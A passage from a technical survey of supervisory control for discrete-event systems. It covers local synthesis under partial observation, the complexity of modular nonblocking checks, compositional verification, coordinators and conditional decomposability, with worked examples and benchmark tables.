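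Both properties refer to the language of the whole plant, so checking them directly can require the computation that local synthesis is supposed to avoid. The conditions on shared events are stricter but take much less computation to check.

### When supervisors cannot see every event

If some events are unobservable, a local supervisor can also lose permissiveness because it lacks observations from elsewhere in the plant that might have revealed what its own component did.

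Suppose a sorter sends a parcel left or right, and no sensor shows which. The sorter shares the event "left" with a conveyor, whose motor starts only after a parcel has gone left. Because the motor's start is observable, a supervisor for the whole plant can infer from it that the parcel went left, but a supervisor that observes only the sorter's events has to allow for both possibilities.

Komenda and Masopust exclude such cases with a condition called modified observation consistency (MOC). Take any run s of the whole plant, and any run t of component i that looks the same to the component's observer as what the component did in s. MOC requires a run s′ of the whole plant that looks the same as s to the global observer and in which component i does t. The sorter violates MOC when s is "left" followed by the start of the motor and t is "right", because no run of the plant has the parcel going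 right and the motor starting.

The paper concerns supervisors that enforce normality, a condition under which the supervisor's observations always determine whether the system has kept to the specification. If each component has its own specification and the local supervisors are maximally permissive and nonconflicting, their joint behaviour is always safe. It equals the behaviour under the best single supervisor if, in addition, MOC holds and each component's model contains only runs that the rest of the plant makes possible.

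The second requirement is mostly a modelling decision, since an engineer can replace a component's language with its projection from the whole plant. MOC is harder because no algorithm can check it, even for plants with only five events. Miao, Komenda and colleagues proved this in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2026); the question was still open in 2023.

Miao and colleagues base their proof on a simpler description of MOC. MOC holds exactly if, whenever a global observation and a run of the component agree on their shared events, both come from a single run of the plant. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary relation between strings, encoded by a finite automaton, contains all pairs of strings. For any such relation, they construct a plant that satisfies MOC if and only if the relation contains all pairs.

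They also proved that no algorithm can check observation consistency, the original, weaker condition. This condition requires only that any two component runs that look alike locally correspond to some pair of global runs that also look alike. The sorter satisfies it because "left" and "right" look the same to both observers before the motor starts.

Both conditions become checkable if every cycle of the plant contains an observable event that also belongs to the component, but checking them is still PSPACE-complete. Masopust (2026), in *Complexity of Local Observation Consistency in Discrete-Event Systems*, showed that local observation consistency, a companion condition in hierarchical control, can be checked in polynomial time when the plant is deterministic. The time is polynomial in the number of states of the whole plant, though, so state explosion remains a problem.

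Komenda and Masopust proved that MOC holds whenever all shared events are observable, which gives engineers a sufficient condition they can use in practice. In the sorter example, a sensor for "left" would be enough. If all shared events are also controllable, the local supervisors achieve the largest behaviour that is both controllable and normal, subject to the same requirements on the models and on conflict.

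### The patient table

Komenda and Masopust tested these results on the patient table of an MRI scanner, using a model that Theunissen designed in 2015. Their version of the plant has four components: the vertical axis, the horizontal axis, a small one-state component and the user interface. The product of these components has 3,840 states, 75,500 transitions and 41 events. There are four specifications, one for each axis, one for the two axes together and one for the user interface.

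Two of the specifications concern several components and do not split into separate specifications for each component. To split them, the researchers gave those components a common set of extra events. In a smaller example from the same paper, two trains share a bridge but no events, and each train's supervisor needs to know only when the other train signals that it is waiting. Finding a suitable set of extra events takes polynomial time, but finding a smallest one is NP-hard.

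The table compares the local supervisors with a single supervisor for the same specification. The last row covers all four specifications at once.

| Specification | Components concerned | Local supervisors | Their states in total | States of a single supervisor | Time, local | Time, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical axis | 1 | 1 | 15 | same supervisor | 0.01 s | same |
| Horizontal axis | 1 | 1 | 80 | same supervisor | 0.03 s | same |
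| Both axes | 3 | 3 | 1,931 | 2,064 | 2.66 s | 9.37 s |
| User interface | 4 | 4 | 1,308 | 211,200 | 2.72 s | out of memory |
| All four | 4 | 9 | 3,334 | 68,672 | 5.42 s | 4,006 s |

Overall, local synthesis was more than 700 times faster, and the local supervisors had about a twentieth as many states as the single one. A computer check also confirmed that the nine local supervisors together do exactly what the single one does. Most of the reduction in states came from the user interface. For the specification on both axes, the local supervisors had almost as many states in total as the single one.

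Theunissen's original model assumed that every event was observable. Komenda and Masopust chose which events to treat as unobservable, keeping all shared and added events observable so that their theorems would apply. The study therefore shows how much local synthesis can save when the theorems' conditions hold, but not how often real systems meet them.

### Accepting some loss

Some recent applications require local synthesis to guarantee safety, but not to be as permissive as synthesis from the whole plant. Al-Rousan and colleagues give each bus in a power grid, a node where lines, generators and loads connect, its own controller, based on a model of only that bus and its direct neighbours. They prove that the controlled grid stays within the specification, but not that the controllers intervene as little as possible.

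In simulations of the 300-bus grid that began with two line failures, the median loss of power was 4,454 megawatts without control, 2,770 with the local controllers, and 1,782 with a centralized emergency method that optimizes over the whole grid. Al-Rousan and colleagues attribute the difference between the local and centralized results to the local controllers' limited information. This difference does not directly measure lost permissiveness, because the centralized method is not a supervisor in the sense used here. In one 30-bus scenario, however, more power was also lost with the local controllers than with the group's earlier centralized supervisor.

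Hu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems*, apply local synthesis to fault prediction. Their supervisors restrict each component so that an observer can predict every fault before it happens. If the local supervisors are nonconflicting, the same holds for the whole system, so there is no need to build the global plant. However, even if faults in every component can be predicted a fixed number of observations ahead, this may not be true for the whole system.

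## How hard is it to check that the parts will not block one another?

A single automaton is easy to check for blocking, in time proportional to its size. An algorithm searches forwards from the initial state to find every state the system can reach, and backwards from the marked states to find every state from which it can still finish. The automaton blocks if it can reach a state from which it cannot finish. Controlling a single system is also easy if the supervisor observes every event. Tsitsiklis (1987) notes in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* that dynamic programming solves this problem.

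The problem becomes hard when the input is a list of components. Twenty components with ten states each have 200 states in total, but their product can have 10²⁰. An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the product may therefore be too slow to use. Working from the components alone would be much better, but there is almost certainly no fast way to do this in general.

### The worst case

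The results use three classes of problems. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. P lies inside NP, which lies inside PSPACE. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most experts believe that P is smaller than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no PSPACE-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

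Gohari and Wonham (2000), in *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework*, proved that designing a supervisor is NP-hard when the plant consists of m components running concurrently, and also when the specification is the intersection of n smaller ones. They concluded that designers cannot, in general, avoid constructing a state space whose size is exponential in m + n.

Rohloff and Lafortune strengthened this result by showing that many modular problems are PSPACE-complete. This is stronger evidence that no fast algorithm exists, but it also means that the problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. To look for a violation, their algorithm places a marker on the current state of each component, generates events one at a time and moves the markers. The markers take up less memory than the description of the components, so the algorithm never has to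 store the product, though it may still run for an exponentially long time.

### From a common word to a conflict

The hardness proofs start from a problem that Dexter Kozen studied in 1977, which is to decide whether several given automata all accept some common string. The shortest such string can be very long even when the automata are small. For example, suppose five automata accept only repeats of a single event, and the number of repeats must be divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 respectively. The automata have 28 states in total, but the shortest nonempty string that all five accept has 2,310 events.

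Kozen proved that the common-word problem is PSPACE-complete by encoding the run of a computer with limited memory as one long string of snapshots. Each automaton checks that three neighbouring symbols at one fixed position change correctly from one snapshot to the next. A string that all the automata accept encodes a correct run that ends in the answer "yes". An algorithm for the common-word problem could therefore solve any problem in PSPACE.

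Masopust (2017), in *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*, gives a short translation from common words to blocking. It starts with automata B₁, …, Bₙ that all have the same events, and changes them as follows:

1. Add a new event x, which all the automata share.
2. In each Bᵢ, let x lead from every marked state to a new state dᵢ.
3. In B₁ only, let a further x lead from d₁ to another new state.
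4. Mark every state except d₁.

Each of the new automata is nonblocking on its own, because from d₁ the first one can still take x and reach a marked state. When they run together, x can occur only if every automaton is in one of its originally marked states, meaning they have just produced a common word. The system then enters (d₁, …, dₙ), an unmarked state that it cannot leave because the other automata have no second x. If there is no common word, x never occurs and every reachable state is marked. The system therefore blocks exactly when a common word exists. Since the translation adds only n + 1 states, a fast test for blocking would also be a fast test for common words.

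### Which questions are hard

The table lists the main results of Rohloff and Lafortune and of Masopust. "Modular" means that the number of automata is not fixed in advance.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Do several nonblocking automata block when they run together? | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, if they share only one event | NP-complete |
| The same, if they share no events | They never block |
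| Can some supervisor make a modular plant generate exactly a given prefix-closed language? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a given supervisor ever try to disable an uncontrollable event of a modular plant? | PSPACE-complete |
| Do several supervisors keep one plant within one specification? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does one supervisor keep one plant within each of several specifications? | Polynomial |
| Does a modular system allow everything in one given language? | Polynomial |
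| Is it safe to enable one particular event now? | PSPACE-complete |

The existence result has a short proof. Suppose that every event is uncontrollable, so a supervisor cannot disable any of them. A supervisor for the specification then exists only if the plant already generates exactly the specified language. Checking this requires comparing the joint behaviour of many automata with that of a single one, which Rohloff and Lafortune proved is PSPACE-complete even for prefix-closed languages. They changed Kozen's automata so that each accepts every string without a special ending, and accepts a string with that ending only if the part of the computation it checks is correct.

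Prefix-closed specifications are hard here because the plant can have many components, and even one safety rule can then be hard to check. Safety rules never conflict, and an engineer can design a supervisor for each one separately. If the plant is one automaton of manageable size, an algorithm can check it against each rule in turn, however many rules there are. These are the polynomial cases in the table.

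Postponing the computation until the system is running does not help either. An online supervisor decides at each step which events to enable, but it may still have to examine a large part of the state space, because enabling an event is safe only if uncontrollable events cannot lead to a failure afterwards. Rohloff and Lafortune take an arbitrary modular system with no controllable events and add one that must occur before the system starts. Deciding whether to enable this event is as hard as verifying the whole system.

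All these problems become polynomial if the number of modules is fixed, but the exponent grows with that number. If k modules have n states each, they can have nᵏ joint states, which is about 10 million for the workcell with 10 machines of 5 states. Masopust gives a finer description of this dependence, in which the nonblocking check needs memory on the order of g(m) log m if the number of modules is at most g(m), where m is the length of the input.

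Components may share only one event in timed models, where that event is the tick of a global clock. This makes the check easier because, apart from private events, the system can only tick. An algorithm can compute which states each component may be in after k ticks by repeatedly squaring a matrix of its transitions, which is fast even when k is very large. The problem is still NP-complete, because components that count ticks modulo different prime numbers can together encode a logical formula. The remainders of the tick count represent the truth values of the variables, and all the components are in marked states at once only when those values make the formula true.

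### Enumerating states and representing them compactly

The most direct practical method is to build the product and search it. *Programming a fast explicit conflict checker* (Malik, 2016) describes programs that can explore more than 100 million states on standard computers.

Symbolic methods avoid listing the states. They encode each state as a row of bits and represent a set of states by a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions about those bits that ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". The diagram stores identical parts only once. The set of all states whose first bit is 1, for example, needs only one question, however many bits each state has.

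*A survey on compositional algorithms for verification and synthesis in supervisory control* (Malik, Mohajerani and Fabian, 2023) cites a 1992 report of verification with 10²⁰ states and beyond. *Supervisor Synthesis based on Abstractions of Nondeterministic Automata* (Su, van Schuppen and Rooda, 2008) cites a synthesis method that combines the diagrams with a tree-structured description of the states and handles 10²⁴ states. But the twenty small components mentioned above already reach 10²⁰ states.

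### Simplifying the components before composing them

Compositional verification tries to keep the product from becoming large in the first place. Graf and Steffen proposed the general scheme in 1990. Flordal and Malik, in *Modular Nonblocking Verification Using Conflict Equivalence* (2006), adapted it to the nonblocking check and built it into Supremica, a software tool for discrete-event systems. Hugo Flordal was at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and Robi Malik at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, and researchers at both universities have continued the work. The procedure is a loop:

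1. Hide the events that only one component uses, by replacing each of them with a silent event τ. The component can still make the move, but no other component takes part in it or can prevent it.
2. Replace the component with a smaller one that blocks in the same contexts.
3. Choose two or more components and replace them with their synchronous product. Events that only these components used are now private to the product, so the next round can hide them.
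4. Repeat until a single automaton is left, and check whether it is nonblocking.

To make "blocks in the same contexts" precise, Flordal and Malik use a relation called conflict equivalence. Two automata G and H are conflict equivalent if, for every automaton T,

G ∥ T is nonblocking if and only if H ∥ T is nonblocking.

T stands for the rest of the system. Because the definition covers every possible T, replacing G with H never changes the answer, so a program can simplify one component without examining the others. Composition and hiding also preserve conflict equivalence, so the program can apply it again at every stage of the loop.

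The machine from the 1989 survey shows one abstraction step. Only its idle state is marked. Suppose the other components use "start" and "finish" but not "breakdown" or "repair".

| State | Original machine | After hiding | After simplifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | start → working | start → working | start → working |
| Working | finish → idle; breakdown → down | finish → idle; τ → down | finish → idle; τ → idle |
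| Down | repair → idle | τ → idle | removed |

Once the two events are hidden, a broken machine can only become idle, and no other component can affect this. The program can therefore delete the down state and let the silent move lead straight to idle. This removes one state per machine, so ten such machines have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states instead of 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

The remaining silent move has to stay. Suppose a second component waits for "finish" after every "start". If the machine breaks down after a start and is repaired, it is idle and can only start again, while the second component is still waiting for "finish", so the system deadlocks. The simplified machine still has this deadlock. If the program had instead erased the hidden events from the machine's language, the resulting automaton could always finish after a start, and the program would have missed the deadlock.

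If the machine had no repair event, then after a start it could silently enter a state from which it could never finish, whatever the rest of the system did. It would therefore conflict with any context that permits "start", so the program could simplify the machine differently, by replacing everything after "start" with a single dead state.

Most of the reduction in Flordal and Malik's experiments comes from observation equivalence, an older relation that merges states with the same possible futures, ignoring silent moves. Conflict equivalence allows more states to be merged. Suppose event a leads unpredictably to one of two states. Only b can happen next in either state, but b is then followed by c in one and by d in the other. Observation equivalence keeps the two states separate because their futures differ. But whether the choice between c and d happens at a or at b does not affect blocking,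 because the rest of the system has to handle both outcomes. The program can therefore merge the two states and postpone the choice to b.

No general method efficiently produces the smallest equivalent automaton, which may not be unique. Flordal and Malik give three different six-state automata that are conflict equivalent and cannot be made smaller. Their program applies rules like those above wherever they fit. Su and colleagues use another abstraction, which has at most one more state than the original. If a supervisor is nonblocking with their abstraction, it is also nonblocking with the real plant, but the converse holds only under an extra condition on the marked states.

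### Results on industrial models

Flordal and Malik tested their program on a desktop computer with a 2.67 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory. The table gives some of the results. The last two models are artificial and repeat the same part many times. In the dining philosophers problem, each philosopher at a round table needs two forks and shares each one with a neighbour.

| Model | Automata | States of the full system | States of the largest automaton built | Time | Result |
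|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated guided vehicles | 16 | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 413 | 0.50 s | nonblocking |
| BMW central locking | 65 | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1,897 | 5.0 s | nonblocking |
| BMW central locking, blocking variant | 64 | 6.3 × 10¹⁰ | 11 | 0.13 s | blocking |
| Metal-processing cell | 67 | 3.0 × 10¹¹ | 810 | 5.4 s | nonblocking |
| Large manufacturing system | 117 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 1,050 | 6.2 s | nonblocking |
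| Toy railway | 84 | 13,680 | 1,800 | 12 s | blocking |
| 1,024 dining philosophers | 2,048 | 8.5 × 10⁶⁷⁴ | 35 | 41 s | blocking |
| Transfer line with 512 cells | 2,560 | 5.8 × 10⁹²⁴ | 24 | 3.3 min | nonblocking |

The blocking variant of the central locking system took much less time because the program can stop as soon as an intermediate automaton has no marked state left. The toy railway took longer than any other industrial model, although it has only 13,680 states, few enough to enumerate directly. The size of the full system is evidently a poor predictor of this method's running time.

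The time to check the transfer line grew faster than linearly with the number of cells, but far more slowly than exponentially. It rose from 5.7 seconds for 128 cells to 29 seconds for 256 and 3.3 minutes for 512, although the largest automaton had 24 states each time. Flordal and Malik describe the time for the repetitive models as growing linearly with the number of parts, which does not match these figures.

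The difficulty of the check depends heavily on the order in which the automata are composed. In these experiments, Flordal and Malik usually considered every pair that includes the automaton with the fewest transitions, and composed the pair with the highest proportion of private events. This worked badly for the dining philosophers, so they used a different strategy there.

*Compositional Verification in Supervisory Control* (Flordal and Malik, 2009) also translates controllability into a nonblocking problem, so that the same program can check both. However, a program can often verify a safety property by checking only a few of the components. If those already rule out a violation, the others cannot introduce one, because they can only restrict the system further. This does not work for nonblocking, because another component may create a deadlock or keep the system away from one.

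### Why both kinds of result can be true

The hardness theorems concern worst-case inputs, and the inputs in the proofs are very unlike a factory. In Kozen's construction, all the automata have the same events, so no event becomes private until the last two automata are composed, and the program cannot hide any events before then. The counters in Masopust's proof for one shared event have no private events, and composing counters with different prime periods produces a cycle as long as the product of the periods.

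In many industrial models, by contrast, most events concern only a few components. After a few compositions these events are private, and hiding them makes it possible to merge states before the product grows. According to Malik and colleagues, the method needs at most 2n − 1 rounds of hiding and simplifying and n − 1 compositions for n components. In the worst case, nothing shrinks and the final automaton is as large as the full product. The running time is then multiplied by a factor proportional to n, provided each simplification takes no longer than the final check. When simplification works well, the final automaton can be exponentially smaller than the product.

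The benchmarks therefore neither weaken the theorems nor guarantee success on a new system. Flordal and Malik took their examples from the literature, and point out that the repetitive ones are easier than one would expect from their state counts, because they consist of essentially the same small problem repeated many times. The method could still fail on a plant in which every component takes part in most events. Gohari and Wonham recommended in 2000 that researchers look for special structure in plants and specifications that allows faster algorithms. Loose coupling is one such structure, and compositional verification can exploit it without an engineer identifying it first.

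## How does a coordinator remove a conflict?

In the example with two users and two resources, the guards of A and B together leave one bad state, (1, 1), in which each user waits for the other. A third supervisor can remove this state by preventing a user from taking a first resource while the other user holds anything. It needs only two states, "free" and "in use". Either user's first take moves it from free to in use, and a release moves it back. With this supervisor added, the system keeps the same five states as under the best single supervisor.

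Liu and colleagues define a coordinator as a higher-level supervisor used only to remove blocking states. It runs alongside the other supervisors and can't break the safety rules they enforce, because it only forbids additional events.

The hard part is finding the coordinator. With both guards running, the two users have only six joint states, and it is easy to see which one to delete. For a large system, modular design was supposed to avoid computing all the joint states. Wonham and colleagues warn that coordination may therefore be as infeasible as the original problem. The usual solution is to shrink each module before combining it with the others.

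### Computing a coordinator from small models

Suppose each user takes 97 private steps after acquiring both resources and before releasing them. Each user then has 100 states, and the plant has 10,000. The private steps don't affect who waits for whom, so an engineer can erase them from the model. This returns each user to three states, and the same two-state coordinator removes the deadlock in the large system.

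*Coordination Control of Discrete-Event Systems Revisited* (Komenda, Masopust and van Schuppen, 2013) gives a general procedure of this kind. The input is a set of modules, each nonblocking on its own. A module is typically a supervisor combined with the part of the plant it controls.

1. Choose a set of events Σ₀ that contains every event that two or more modules share. Add further events if the observer property, defined below, requires them.
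2. Apply the natural projection P₀ to each module, which erases all events outside Σ₀.
3. Compose the resulting small models.
4. Compute a maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor for the composition, in the same way as for a single plant. This supervisor is the coordinator.

If step 4 deletes nothing, the modules do not conflict and need no coordinator.

Step 4 has to account for uncontrollable events. In the shop example, the two supervisors together rule out both ways of sending the goods. A coordinator can't forbid the customer's request for delivery, so it has to forbid accepting the order.

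### The observer property

Erasing events can hide a conflict. Suppose a robot picks up either a drill or a saw and then uses it on a workpiece. A clamp takes part in both the "drill" and "saw" events but currently allows only "drill". The task is complete when the robot has drilled or sawn the workpiece.

The robot and the clamp share only "drill" and "saw". If Σ₀ contains just these two events, the small model of the robot allows either at any time. When this model is composed with the clamp, it can always drill and finish. The procedure therefore finds no conflict, even though the real robot gets stuck if it picks up the saw.

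The observer property excludes such cases. Let L be the set of tasks that a module completes. The projection P₀ is an observer for L if the following holds for every string s in L̄ and every string t of events in Σ₀:

if P₀(s)t ∈ P₀(L), then there is a string u such that su ∈ L and P₀(u) = t.

This is the property from local synthesis, stated for completed tasks. It requires that, whatever the module has done so far, it can still finish in every way that its small model can. The robot violates this condition because, after it has picked up the saw, the small model can still finish by drilling but the robot cannot.

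Keeping "pick up saw" in Σ₀ would be enough for this clamp, because the coordinator could then forbid it. But the projection would still not be an observer, because the small model would still allow "pick up saw" after the robot has picked up the drill. If the clamp allowed only sawing, the procedure would not detect that the robot can get stuck with the drill. The projection becomes an observer once Σ₀ contains both pick-up events.

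With observers, the coordinator is certain to remove every conflict. Suppose the system has executed a string s under the coordinator. The coordinator is nonblocking, so some continuation t completes a task in the composed small models. The observer property lets each module carry out its own part of t, with private events in between, and end in a marked state. The modules share no events outside Σ₀, so their private events can't interfere with each other. The whole system can therefore complete a task after s.

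The observer property also ensures that the projected automaton has no more states than the original. Without it, the projected automaton can have exponentially more, because one of its states may have to stand for a whole set of original states. *On Conditional Decomposability* (Komenda, Masopust and van Schuppen, 2012) cites automata with r states and four events for which a projection needs 3·2ʳ⁻² − 1 states. For r = 20, that is 786,431.

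Checking the property for a module with n states takes time proportional to n², and extending Σ₀ until it holds takes time proportional to n³. Finding the smallest extension is NP-hard, so programs compute a reasonably small one instead. Since checking for conflict is PSPACE-complete, this procedure can't be fast on every input. In bad cases Σ₀ grows to include nearly all the events, and the small models are then about as large as the modules.

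### Keeping the coordinator from forbidding too much

The observer property guarantees that the result is nonblocking, but the coordinator may forbid more than necessary. This happens when the projection erases a controllable event that the coordinator would have needed to forbid.

Suppose an operator can fill a tank and then heat it. Once the tank is hot, pressure can build up, which no supervisor can prevent. The tank then has to be vented, but one supervisor, which enforces an emissions rule, forbids venting. Every state counts as complete except the one where the tank is under pressure. The table compares three choices of Σ₀, and the projection is an observer for all three.

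| Events in Σ₀ | What the coordinator forbids | What the tank can still do |
|---|---|---|
| pressure, vent | no coordinator exists | – |
| fill, pressure, vent | filling | stay empty |
| heat, pressure, vent | heating | be filled |

In the first case, pressure can build up from the start in the small model, which contains no earlier event to forbid. In the second, pressure can build up directly after filling, so the coordinator has to forbid filling. The coordinator matches the best single supervisor only in the third case.

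A condition called output control consistency rules out the first two choices. It requires that, whenever an uncontrollable event in Σ₀ occurs, all the erased events since the previous event in Σ₀, or since the start if there is none, are uncontrollable. Komenda and Masopust explain in *A Bridge between Decentralized and Coordination Control* that if one of these erased events were controllable, erasing it would remove the chance to forbid it, and the coordinator would have to intervene earlier. When the condition holds, the coordinator can ignore these erased events without losing any control, because no supervisor could have forbidden them.

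*Supervisory Control Architecture for Discrete-Event Systems* (Feng and Wonham, 2008) gives sufficient conditions for modular supervisors and coordinators to be jointly nonblocking and maximally permissive. According to Liu and colleagues, it is enough for every projection to be both an observer and output control consistent. Local control consistency, the weaker condition from local synthesis, can replace output control consistency.

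### Coordinating filters

Conflict equivalence allows smaller abstractions than the observer property does. Hill, Tilbury and Lafortune (2008), in *Modular Supervisory Control with Equivalence-Based Conflict Resolution*, use it to compute coordinators, which they call coordinating filters. Their procedure follows the loop of compositional verification, but it adds the controlled modules one at a time and checks for blocking after each composition. When a composition blocks, the procedure adds a filter before it continues. The filter must meet three requirements:

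- The composition is nonblocking when the filter is running.
- The filter never forbids an uncontrollable event.
- The filter does not depend on any event that the procedure has already hidden.

However, these abstractions can be nondeterministic. The same observed events may lead to two different states, one in which the filter should forbid an event and one in which it need not. The filter can't distinguish the states, so it has to make the same decision in both. Converting the abstraction into a deterministic automaton doesn't help, because the conversion can make a blocking automaton nonblocking and can increase its size exponentially.

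Hill and colleagues therefore use filters whose decisions depend only on the states the abstraction may currently be in, and not on how it got there. A program can compute such a filter in polynomial time, but it may be too strict. It may even be empty, so that nothing can happen. In that case an engineer can hide fewer events or add the modules in a different order.

In a test on a model of a flexible manufacturing system with six machines and five buffers, blocking first appeared when the fourth of the five modules was added, and one filter was enough for the whole system. The largest automaton built had 136 states and 405 transitions, compared with 13,248 states and 46,424 transitions for the composition of all the machines and buffers. With the filter, the system can process five workpieces at a time, one fewer than the best single supervisor allows. A model with 13,248 states is small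 enough to compute that supervisor, so a factory could choose between the smaller computation and the sixth workpiece. For a much larger plant, computing the single supervisor may not be feasible.

### When the specification does not divide

So far, each supervisor has had its own specification. But a specification may also concern the whole system in a way that no component can enforce alone. Modular supervisors then fail even if blocking is ignored.

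*Supervisory Control Synthesis of Discrete-Event Systems using Coordination Scheme* (2010) gives a small example in which one component can execute a₁ and another can execute a₂. After both events, the components can jointly execute u, which is uncontrollable. For illustration, the first machine could insert a battery (a₁) and the second could fit a lid (a₂), after which a press could close the case (u). The specification K forbids the press from closing the case if the lid went on before the battery.

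The first machine's supervisor observes a₁ and u, and the second machine's supervisor observes a₂ and u, so neither can tell whether a₁ or a₂ came first. If an engineer projects K onto each machine's events and recombines the two projections, the result contains a₂a₁u, which is not in K.

The remedy is to let the supervisors observe some of each other's events. Let Σ₀ again contain all the shared events and possibly others, and let Qᵢ be the projection that keeps the events of component i and those in Σ₀. K is conditionally decomposable if

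K = Q₁(K) ∥ Q₂(K) ∥ … ∥ Qₙ(K).

In the example, adding a₂ to Σ₀ is enough. The first machine's supervisor can then observe the order. Since it can't stop the press, it has to forbid inserting the battery once the lid is on. The best single supervisor would do the same. *A Relaxed Framework for Coordination Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2015) uses this example to show that stronger conditions can require more events in Σ₀. Dividing the specification requires only one of a₁ and a₂, but the observer property and output control consistency would require both.

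Komenda and colleagues (2012) give an algorithm that checks conditional decomposability without computing any projections. For two components, it runs two copies of the automaton for K side by side. Each copy represents what one supervisor observes, so the copies must agree only on the events in Σ₀. If the combined run contains a string outside K, then K is not conditionally decomposable.

In the example, when Σ₀ contains only u, both copies execute a₁a₂u, but each contributes only the events its supervisor observes. The second copy can run ahead and contribute a₂ before the first contributes a₁. Both then take u together, and the result is a₂a₁u, which K forbids.

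The algorithm uses the same search to extend Σ₀. When the combined run reaches an event that K does not allow, the algorithm adds this event to Σ₀ and starts again. If the event is already in Σ₀, as u is here, it adds another one, a₁ or a₂. The process always ends, because every specification is conditionally decomposable once Σ₀ contains all the events.

For a specification with |Q| states, |E| events and n components, the check takes time proportional to n|E||Q|³, and for two components, computing the extension takes time proportional to |E|²|Q|³. The time for the check grows only linearly with n, but |Q| can be large if the specification combines many rules. The extension is not always the smallest possible. Komenda and colleagues proved in 2013 that finding a smallest extension is NP-hard, even for two components and a finite specification. Their proof translates the set cover problem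 into this one. The set cover problem asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element of a given collection, and each event added to Σ₀ corresponds to a chosen set.

Once Σ₀ is fixed, the computation has two stages. The first projects the components onto Σ₀, composes the projections and computes a supervisor for this small plant. The second computes a supervisor for each component combined with the controlled small plant. If these local supervisors conflict, the procedure at the start of this section adds another coordinator.

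Σ₀ may contain enough events to divide the specification but too few to control the system. Suppose component 1 can execute a, component 2 can execute b, and after both events, the components can jointly execute the uncontrollable event u. The specification allows only a. A single supervisor would forbid b, so u could never occur. But if Σ₀ contains only u, the small plant can execute u immediately, and no supervisor for it can enforce the specification. Adding b to Σ₀ solves the problem, just as adding "heat" does for the tank.

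A railway crossing in the 2013 paper shows how the work is divided when Σ₀ is small. Two one-way tracks cross, each with a traffic light and sensors where trains enter and leave. The lights must take turns, at most three trains may enter on one green light, and a light may turn green only when all the trains from the other track have left. Σ₀ needs only three of the system's eight events: the two changes to green and one of the two changes to red. The supervisor for each track counts the trains on that track and can keep the other track's light from turning green until they have left.

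The events in Σ₀ also add overhead while the system runs, since every local supervisor has to be informed of each one when it occurs. If Σ₀ becomes too large, Komenda and colleagues recommend dividing the components into loosely connected groups, each with its own coordinator.

### Several levels of coordinators

Feng and Wonham's architecture also works in groups. In the procedure Liu and colleagues describe, a program first computes a supervisor for each specification on its local plant and sorts these supervisors into groups. It then checks each group for conflict, adds a coordinator where necessary, and uses an observer to replace the group with a small model. The small models become the modules of the next level, and the program repeats these steps until one group is left.

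The choice of groups affects how much work each level takes. Earlier studies often chose the groups by hand. Grouping all modules that share an event is automatic, but it tends to produce very large groups. Adding modules in a fixed order is automatic too, but there is no known general way to find a good order.

Liu and colleagues use Markov clustering, a method for finding densely connected groups in a network. For every pair of specifications, the program counts the plant components that both involve. It converts these counts into the probabilities of a random walk from one specification to another. Then it alternates between two operations:

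- Expansion squares the matrix of probabilities, which corresponds to taking two steps of the walk at once.
- Inflation raises each probability to a power β and rescales the results, so that likely moves become likelier and unlikely ones fade.

The walk ends up confined to separate groups. A larger β gives more and smaller groups.

They tested the method on a workcell with five automated guided vehicles, three workstations and nine specifications. For every value of β they tried, one coordinator was enough. The table gives some of the results, with times measured on a personal computer.

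| β | Groups of supervisors | States of the coordinator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 64 | 13.2 s |
| 3 | 3 | 51 | 17.9 s |
| 3.5 | 3 | 27 | 17.9 s |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 19.1 s |
| 5.5 | 5 | 10 | 22.1 s |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 123.9 s |

Smaller groups gave a smaller coordinator up to β = 4, but after that they only increased the computation time. The automatically computed coordinator is close in size to the 7-state one that Feng and Wonham had found by analysing the system's structure in detail. Liu and colleagues also confirmed that, for β = 4, the nine supervisors and the coordinator together do exactly what the best single supervisor does.

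Someone still has to choose β, although Liu and colleagues call the method fully automated. If β is too small, the groups are too large to check efficiently. If it is too large, each module forms its own group, and the program never finishes. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with any value and adjusting it based on how long the conflict checks take and whether the number of groups keeps falling.

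A larger test is the Production Cell, a standard benchmark modelled on a metal-processing plant, with about 10⁸ states. Cai and Wonham (2009) handled it with a decentralized and hierarchical procedure, then distributed the control among the plant's components. *Supervisor localization for large discrete-event systems* (Cai and Wonham, 2010) describes the resulting design, in which every component has its own set of local controllers. The advantage of the procedure here is that it produces control logic in small pieces, each belonging to a particular machine. The benchmark does not show that only coordinators can handle a system of this size, because programs that search state by state can also explore around 10⁸ states when they check for conflict.

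## Can the structure of a system rule conflict out in advance?

Engineers check for conflict, or compute a coordinator, after designing the supervisors. They can also design a system so that no conflict can arise, by restricting how the subsystems interact, by writing the requirements in a form known not to cause conflict, or by starting from a single correct supervisor and splitting it among the components.

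### Interfaces between subsystems

Circuit designers and programmers treat a component as a black box that the rest of the system uses only through an interface. Leduc, Brandin and colleagues (2005) apply this idea to supervisors in *Hierarchical Interface-Based Supervisory Control*. They divide a system into a high level that sends requests and a low level that carries them out and sends back answers. The interface is a small automaton that fixes which requests are possible at each point and which answers may follow.

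Suppose the low level is a drilling cell. The high level can request "drill", and the cell answers "done" or "failed". After "failed", the interface allows only the request "repair", which the cell answers with "repaired". The cell's private events, such as lowering the drill, do not appear in the interface.

The system must meet six conditions, called interface consistency:

1. The two levels share no events except requests and answers.
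2. In the interface, requests and answers alternate, starting with a request. The marked states are those in which no request is waiting for an answer.
3. The high level accepts every answer that the interface allows.
4. The low level accepts every request that the interface allows.
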